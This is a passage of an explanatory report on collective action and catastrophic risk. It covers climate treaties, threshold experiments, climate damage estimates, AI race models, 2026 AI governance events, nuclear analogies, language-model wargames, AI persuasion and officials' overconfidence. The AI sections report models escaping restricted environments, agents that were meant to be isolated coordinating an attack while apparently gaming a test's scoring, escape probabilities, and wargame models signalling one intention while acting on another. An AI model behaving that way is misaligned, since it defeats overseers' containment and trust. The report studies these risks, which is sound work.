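The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable incentive. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it. But the country could avoid this penalty by demanding an easier target for the next period or by leaving the treaty.

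Ozone was also the easier problem. A small number of companies made the chemicals and soon found substitutes, and American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its use even if no other country did. Barrett acknowledged this, and a comparison of two treaties can't separate the effects of their design from those of lower costs. His remedy would also be hard to apply to climate change. Almost every product takes fossil fuel to make, so a ban on trade with outsiders would badly hurt the countries that imposed it. Outsiders may therefore doubt that anyone would carry it out, just as an adversary may doubt a nuclear threat made on an ally's behalf. The European Union has chosen a milder version, a charge from 2026 on the emissions from making imported steel, cement and a few other goods.

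### An experiment with a shared target

Environmental thresholds change the problem because one more contribution may decide whether everyone suffers a disaster. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested how people behave in that situation in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students into groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund and then saw what the others had put in. If the fund reached 120 euros, the players kept their remaining money and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

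A fair share was 20 euros. If all six pay it, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each risks losing all 40 euros. When the chance of loss is 90 percent, each keeps 40 × 0.1 = 4 euros on average.

| Chance of loss if the fund falls short | Each keeps if all pay 20 | Each keeps on average if all pay nothing | Groups that reached 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
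| 50 percent | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk of loss, players did better by keeping their money, so the result does not show a failure to cooperate. At 50 percent, keeping the money and contributing enough to meet the target had the same average payoff. A cautious player should then prefer the certain 20 euros from meeting the target, but only one group met it.

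In the 90 percent groups, if five players have paid 20 euros each, the sixth gains by paying 20 too, because that means keeping 20 euros for certain instead of 4 on average. But a player who expects the others to hold back should also hold back, since one person can pay at most 40 of the 120 euros needed. Players are also tempted to let the others pay extra, because if the other five give 24 each, the sixth keeps all 40.

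The groups that failed when the risk of losing their remaining money was 90 percent came close to the target, so most of what their members paid was wasted. Suppose such a group is 4 euros short in the last round and one player has 22 left. Paying 4 would leave that player 18 for certain, while refusing would leave 2.20 on average if nobody else covered the shortfall. The players probably misjudged what others would do more than they misjudged the odds.

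Later versions of the game were closer to real negotiations. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between 20 and 60 euros, and the poorer ones gave a larger share of their money. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind.

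### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew that they needed 120 euros, but governments don't know, for example, how much warming would make the loss of an ice sheet unstoppable. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested experimentally how much this matters. When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they were unsure how bad the damage would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

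The reason shows up in Milinski's game if the target could be anywhere from 60 to 180 euros, with every value equally likely. Suppose each player has paid 20 euros, so the fund holds 120 and has an even chance of being large enough. One more euro raises that chance by 1/120. To the player who pays it, with 20 euros at stake and a 90 percent chance of losing them if the group fails, the improvement is worth

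0.9 × 20 × 1/120 = 0.15 euros.

The payment costs the player 55 cents on average, because the player already had a 45 percent chance of losing that euro. The six players together gain 90 cents from it, so the payment would benefit the group, but no single member has a reason to make it. This is the ordinary collective action problem. When the target is known, however, the payment that completes the fund protects everything the payer has left.

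Better science could therefore change behaviour as well as forecasts, but in this example it would have to narrow the range of possible targets from 120 euros to about 33 before one more euro was worth paying. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* draws a more encouraging lesson from later experiments, in which groups that faced an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups that faced no threshold. Telling governments about a dangerous threshold probably makes them do more, though not necessarily enough to stay below it.

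The students played for small sums, and their games ended the same day. In climate policy, the people who pay may live decades before those who benefit, which should make cooperation harder. But climate negotiators meet year after year and can reward or punish one another in ways the students could not.

### Which policies have cut emissions?

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that the evidence for free riding is weak, because governments have adopted and abandoned climate policies with little regard to what other countries did. If free riding were the only obstacle, no country would do much on its own. They thought domestic conflict between those who gain and those who lose from a policy explained more. On that view, a treaty matters less than whether a government can find measures that work and survive politically.

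In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) made the broadest attempt to find climate policies that work. They started from about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They searched each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport for sudden falls that economic growth, population, weather and trends in similar countries could not explain. Then they checked which policies had changed within about two years of each fall.

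Stechemesser and colleagues found 69 large falls in emissions, averaging 19.4 percent, and matched 63 to at least one policy. In Britain's electricity sector, emissions dropped in 2015 and again in 2016. Earlier research had credited this mostly to the minimum carbon price that Britain introduced for power producers in 2013. Stechemesser and colleagues found that the carbon price had come with stricter pollution standards, support for renewable energy and an announcement that coal plants would close.

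Seventy percent of the matched falls occurred alongside two or more policies. Bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector, such as those on fossil-fuel heating, coincided with a fall of about 32 percent when combined with other policies and 13 percent when used alone. Taxes were the main exception, working about as well alone as in combination.

However, carbon prices did not lead to a large fall in emissions from the electricity sectors of developing countries. *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiled the list of policies, attributes this partly to carbon prices that were too low. Stechemesser and colleagues also pointed to electricity markets where prices cannot move freely. They had few cases from these countries, so the finding is tentative.

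The method misses small effects, and most of the 63 successes involved several policies at once, so the results do not show that 63 policies worked and more than 1,400 failed. Some policies may also have been credited with falls in emissions they did not cause. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly, each sector of each country would have had nearly two every five years, so many falls would have occurred close to a policy by coincidence. Searching for large falls probably exaggerates their size as well, because random variation helps some of them stand out. Stechemesser and colleagues cautioned against treating their figures as the average effect of a type of policy, and said they could not tell whether one measure in a mix accounted for most of its effect.

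Even at face value, the successes saved between 0.6 billion and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 5 percent of what the world now emits in a year. The projected gap in 2030 between emissions under countries' plans and the Paris Agreement's climate targets was 23 billion tonnes. If all 41 countries repeated an average success once in every sector, they would close 26 percent of that gap. If they all matched the best success, they would close 41 percent. Governments know of measures that work, but they have used them too rarely and on too small a scale.

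### Do people want their governments to act?

Public opposition is a weaker reason for inaction on climate change than politicians may think. Gallup surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for its World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 89 percent wanted their government to do more, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. The share willing to give was 62 percent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 percent in the poorest fifth.

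People greatly underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, which was 26 points below the share who were willing, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. This could hold back action if people contribute only when they expect others to. A person whose guess was one percentage point higher was 0.46 points more likely to be willing to pay. If that link were causal, correcting the error would add about 12 points to the willing share.

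The link between people's own willingness to pay and their belief that others would pay may not be causal, because willing people may simply assume that others resemble them. Respondents also did not have to pay anything when they told an interviewer yes. Their answers are still some guide to behaviour, since in a separate American sample, people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than people who said no. But some respondents may have been guessing how many of their neighbours would actually pay, in which case their estimate of 43 percent could be closer to the true share than the 69 percent who said yes.

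*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 techniques that experts had proposed for changing people's views and behaviour on climate change, using 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The effects were small and mostly confined to people who already accepted climate change. Making the problem feel closer in time and place strengthened beliefs most, by 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 percent. Messages that aroused negative emotions made people 12 percent more willing to share information.

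None of the 11 techniques increased the one behaviour that took effort, a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several reduced it. One technique corrected people's mistaken beliefs about how much others cared, but it was not the most effective on any outcome. This is evidence against the idea that publishing accurate figures on how much people care would bring a large change, although a single short message is a weak test of what years of public debate might do.

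### How much should a small chance of disaster count?

Economists advise governments on how far to cut emissions by comparing the cost with the damage avoided. They estimate the damage with a damage function, a formula that converts degrees of warming into lost income. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this kind of modelling, set the loss in the 2016 version of his model at 0.236 percent of world income times the square of the warming in °C. Warming of 3°C then costs 2.1 percent of income, and 6°C costs 8.5 percent, which an economy growing at 2 percent a year would recover in less than five years. Yet *Climate Endgame* cites research that describes warming above 6°C as "an indisputable global catastrophe". Nobody has data from a world that hot, so the formula extends a curve that economists fitted to much milder warming.

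The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that such models leave out the most important part of the problem, which is fat tails, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose each step up in severity makes the loss ten times larger. If each step is also a hundred times less likely, successive steps add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected loss, and the total is about 1.11. If each step is only five times less likely, they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

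Weitzman thought that warming could be the second kind of risk. Scientists have too little experience of extreme warming to rule it out firmly, and he assumed that each remaining dollar matters more as people approach destitution. Under those assumptions, society should pay almost anything to lower the risk slightly. He called this the dismal theorem. He accepted that the loss must have an upper limit, but the right amount to spend then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows.

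Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and how people value money near destitution. By the same reasoning, he argued, society would have to spend nearly everything on preventing asteroid impacts and any other danger with a tiny chance of ending civilisation. He also argued that governments can learn as the planet warms and cut emissions faster if the outlook worsens. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal.

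His first reply is a strong argument against an unlimited willingness to pay, but not against Weitzman's more modest point that unlikely disasters may dominate the calculation. The reply about learning is weaker. Down To Earth notes that heat takes about 25 years to reach a depth of 2,000 metres in the ocean, so some warming is already on its way before anyone can measure it, and a government may learn too late that it has crossed a threshold. Learning also helps only if countries then act together. Half of Milinski's groups failed to do so even when everyone knew the chance of disaster was 90 percent.

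### What happened to the largest damage estimate

The dispute about extremes would matter less if economists could measure ordinary damage accurately. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains why this is hard. Researchers must compare an economy under climate change with the same economy without it, rather than just add up the cost of floods and droughts, and the results can differ considerably with the method.

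In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that climate change would make average income 19 percent lower within 26 years than it would otherwise have been, a loss of 38 trillion dollars a year by 2049. They reached this very high estimate by using past records of weather and income from regions around the world to project how warming would affect growth. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, based new scenarios on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

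Retraction Watch (2025) describes two critiques that followed. The first found that the projected loss for 2100, 62 percent of world output, was about three times similar earlier estimates because of anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. In the second, Christof Schötz argued that the paper's margin of error was too small because it treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. Regions that share a drought or a recession do not provide separate evidence. Once he corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

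Kotz and his co-authors retracted the paper in December 2025. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors planned to submit a new version. The revised analysis, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, lowers the estimated mid-century loss only from 19 to 17 percent. But the likely range widens from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent, according to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages*.

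The central estimate and the first critique concern different dates, and the authors changed their method as well as the Uzbek data. These differences may explain why the estimate changed less than the critique would suggest. Schötz says the revision still ignores strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors reply that such links weaken with distance. The 17 percent figure is provisional until reviewers settle this.

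Other recent work points to higher damage than older models did. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, calculate that ignoring differences in warming between seasons leaves out a loss of growth equal to about 16 percent of the damage in a simpler model. According to the review that Down To Earth describes, the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide could be up to four times earlier estimates.

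A higher estimate of the damage per tonne would change some countries' incentives more than others'. If a tonne did 400 dollars of damage instead of 100, the country in the first example, which bears 5 percent of the damage, would avoid 20 dollars of it by cutting a tonne. The cut would cost 30 dollars, so the country would still gain by leaving the work to others. A country that bears 10 percent would avoid 40 dollars, so it would gain from the same cut even if no other country joined in.

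## What does social science show about the risks of advanced AI?

Companies that develop advanced AI face a collective action problem much like the one countries face over emissions. Each company gains by moving faster, but doing so creates danger for all of them. Unlike a country that leaves emission cuts to others, which only saves money, a company that is less cautious than its rivals may win the market. Researchers have therefore studied AI development as a race.

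### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later work still builds on this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

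A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added x to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

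s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. More enmity also means less safety, because losing hurts more. A higher μ means more safety, because shortcuts rarely change the winner when teams differ widely in skill.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes matters worse, because teams that cannot see how close the race is have no reason to react to it. If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, d. The second team could draw level by setting its own safety at s − d, which would then be its probability of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average, where e is the level of enmity between teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long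 as s is no higher than d/e, so the leader sets s at d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2. A μ of 2 means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All known to everyone |
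|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. When both enmity and μ are low, teams can also be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. The model leaves out another danger of having many teams, the unilateralist's curse, in which the team that most underestimates the risk goes ahead.

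### Which assumptions matter most?

The incentive to race depends heavily on how much a country loses by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of two countries in which a racer accepts a 15 percent chance of disaster. If all goes well, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. Two evenly matched countries that both hold back get 1 − W/2 on average. A country that raced and was certain to win would average 0.85, so racing cannot leave it better off if W is below 0.3. Self-interest could then lead both countries to accept a moratorium. But officials who believe that second place means permanent subordination will assume W is close to 1, whatever its true value.

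The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their safety level only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 4 percent if both keep pace with safety. Racing together is worth more than keeping pace as long as the chance of disaster is below 6 percent a year. When the risk is low, the firms race, and when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The students in the climate game who faced a 90 percent risk were in the same position.

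The effect of information reverses when firms can respond to each other. Hidden progress then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself promotes secrecy, which would make the problem worse. Openness could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether firms can still change course after they learn where their rivals stand.

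There is little evidence on how people behave in races to develop AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

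The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 80 percent. Evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. Because the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment does not show what people do when one competitor's unsafe choice can ruin everyone.

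### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In 2026 some developers slowed down, which a simple race model would not predict. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

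Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI said they supported this. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised to do the same.

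These events fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better than a race in which nobody ever slows down, since a rise in perceived danger should make restraint more attractive. But the pauses are weak evidence that companies will give up a lead, because they were short and followed security failures that exposed OpenAI itself to legal and commercial harm. A company might stop for 11 days to repair its systems even if it did not care about the risk to others. Support for a slowdown can also be self-serving, because rules may protect established firms from new competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns this way.

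On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

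In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines a race between three companies to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's calculations, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance would fall only to 54 percent, because the companies would respond by doing more capability research. A binding accord to limit every company's research would reduce the chance to 6 percent, even if they still used only 5 percent of their computing power for safety.

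These percentages are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The best common limit would stretch the period to 69 months by cutting capability research almost to nothing, which no government has proposed. If the limit could delay progress by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

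Gan's comparison of companies acting alone and together is more useful. If one company adopts the common limit and the other two do not, the chance falls to 57 percent, which is just over a quarter of the reduction achieved by a rule for all three. Gan also finds that the race would end if every company published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and those they published would also reach foreign rivals.

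The US government has since worked to carry out the accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that a new federal task force held its first meeting in mid-October. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said it had set out a path for implementing the commitments. The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should have in regulating AI. In early November, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cited a report arguing that the government still depended on the companies' own assurances because it could not independently assess the most advanced systems.

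### The Hugging Face incident as an accident

The year's best-documented accident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the incident in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

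Normal accident theory explains part of this. The agents interacted along a route nobody had planned for, and acted faster than the people in charge could understand. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Under the theory, earlier decisions also matter, such as how many agents to run at once and how well to separate them from the internet.

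Charles Perrow's work on accidents dealt with components such as valves and warning lights, but AI agents can search for weaknesses in the barriers around them. If each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If the successful agent can tell the others, they may all get out. An engineer who assumes that barriers fail independently and at random will therefore greatly underestimate the risk. Security experts are used to intelligent opponents, so they may be better guides to this part of the problem than accident researchers.

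High-reliability researchers could point to OpenAI's response to the September incident. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the flaws they found and tightened restrictions on internet access. Its wider review led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But the September incident came two months after the one in July, much as false attack warnings recurred at American air defence headquarters in 1979 and 1980. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found further weaknesses during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

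Companies have planned much less for responding to AI disasters than for preventing them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that developers' safety policies specify when to stop or restrict a system but hardly cover how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together to a disaster. A company that prepares for this pays the whole cost, while others get most of the benefit. Mengesha proposes a public register in which each organisation would state in advance what it would do in particular scenarios, so that a regulator could find the gaps. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies might file plans that look good but commit them to little.

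### What transfers from nuclear governance?

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison. The lessons that depend on how governments behave transfer fairly well, because the same kinds of governments would have to agree.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In a 2025 study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals can't be expected to see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from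 getting the bomb. It's unclear whether the United States and China see AI in the same way, although in September they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that secrecy will not delay rivals for long. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies leaked important information despite the strict security at Los Alamos. He argued that a leading AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. Secrecy would probably delay rivals even less at AI companies, whose staff change employers freely.

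Rules for nuclear power plants may transfer to AI better than arms control does. Regulators require an operator to show that a plant is safe before it runs, and operators report incidents so that others can learn from them. A government could ask the same of AI companies within its borders without first reaching an agreement with China. But engineers know far more about how a reactor fails than about how an AI system does, so an AI company would find it harder to show that its system is safe.

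The weakest comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Software is harder to track than uranium because it is not physical or radioactive and can be copied in seconds. AI also changes faster than an international body can write rules, private companies do most of the development, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. Some researchers therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips instead, since few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium, and controlling them does little once someone has stolen or published a finished model.

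Dan Hendrycks and co-authors adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. In their proposal, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a state might not know how close a rival was to building AI capable of world domination, so it could attack too early or too late.

Hatz argues that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts, helps identify approaches that won't work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is true, but if a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it fits AI, no finding could show that the comparison had failed. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it probably missed some researchers who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend.

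### Language models as crisis decision-makers

AI could also raise the risk of war if leaders relied on it for advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied this risk with a wargame between eight fictional countries, each led by a copy of the same large language model. On each of 14 simulated days, the models chose from actions that ranged from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and built up their forces in response to one another. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better, and companies have since replaced all five models.

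Later in 2024, Max Lamparth, who had worked on that study, and other colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts by having both play through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the experts but were more aggressive in some versions. When asked to simulate a discussion among advisers, the models produced implausibly harmonious conversations. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result. A government that used such a model to predict how a particular group of people would act could therefore be badly misled.

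Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models often signalled one intention and acted on another. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never gave in or withdrew.

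The 95 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. The games had no human comparison group, and the 21 games were not independent tests because the same three models played all of them. The rules and the list of available moves may also have encouraged escalation. Payne found that threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, which resembles Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear threats seldom succeed. But language models learn from text that includes such research, so their behaviour is not independent evidence for it.

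The same caution applies outside military games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played Fernández Domingos and Han's race game and followed more extreme policies than people did. If many organisations took advice from the same few models, they would also make more similar mistakes than if they relied on human advisers with different training and experience.

### Can AI change people's minds?

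An adviser's influence also depends on how persuasive it is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people may say they have changed their minds without changing what they do, as in the climate study by Vlasceanu and colleagues.

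Persuading strangers to give to charity is very different from persuading a government to start or avoid a war. A president often has firm views already, hears from many people who disagree, and knows that some of them want to manipulate him. The effect on public opinion could be larger, since one AI system can talk to millions of people at once, but opposing sides could use the same tools and partly offset each other's influence.

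Persuasive answers may also be less reliable. In an earlier set of experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An official who judged such a system by how convincing it sounded could trust it most when it was wrong.

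## How overconfident are leaders and their advisers?

Officials who listen to advice also have their own views, and they may trust those views too much. Overconfidence means being more certain of a judgment, or thinking more highly of one's ability or chances, than the facts support. The term covers several mistakes, and people who make one don't always make the others.

### Three forms of overconfidence

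*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three forms of overconfidence. People can overestimate their own performance, as when a student thinks she got five answers right on a quiz but got only three. They can rank themselves too high, as when a student thinks he came top of the class but half the class did better. They can also be too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers often test for this third form by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges usually contain the right answer less than half the time.

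Overestimating oneself and ranking oneself too high tend to occur on opposite kinds of task, though many researchers had assumed that the three forms of overconfidence have the same cause. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. Yet people tend to believe that they did worse than others on hard tasks and better on easy ones.

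Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about how others did, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects everyone to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and everyone gets 1. After taking it, she might lower her estimate of her own score to 2, but her estimate of other people's scores only to 3.5. She has overestimated her own score and still thinks she did worse than the others. If everyone gets 9 instead, she might guess 8 for herself and 6.5 for the others, so she underestimates her own score but thinks she did better than they did.

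Excessive certainty is more persistent than other forms of overconfidence. How researchers ask the question changes how much of it they find, but they rarely find excessive doubt instead. Evidence of one form of overconfidence is therefore weak evidence of another. For example, a minister can be far too sure about an enemy's plans without thinking he is wiser than his colleagues.

### A survey of 1,894 officials

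*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest direct test of people who work on national security. It covers 63,130 judgments made by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College between 2015 and 2023. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a degree at such a school. About 73 percent of the officials were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. In most of the 19 classes, more than 90 percent of the students took part, so the results don't come from a few unusual volunteers.

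Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, without looking anything up. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. A random subset of the answers used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of percentages.

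Friedman found that officials were much too certain of their judgments. Statements that they thought had a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. The article's introduction gives this figure as 58 percent, possibly because the results section takes its figures from a smoothed curve. When officials were completely certain, giving a chance of either 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

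The table compares the officials with 775 online workers, who took the same survey as one of the War College classes, and with volunteers from the Good Judgment Project.

| Stated chance | True, officials | True, online workers | True, Good Judgment Project volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent |
| 95 percent | 62 percent | 55 percent | 85 percent |

The volunteers are only loosely comparable to the officials, because they answered different questions and could do research first. The online workers are a better comparison, and they were about as overconfident as the officials, so a career in national security seems to do little to reduce overconfidence. Friedman says in *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, an account of the study published by Dartmouth, his university, that he has found similar biases among students and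 financial professionals.

### What excessive certainty cost the officials

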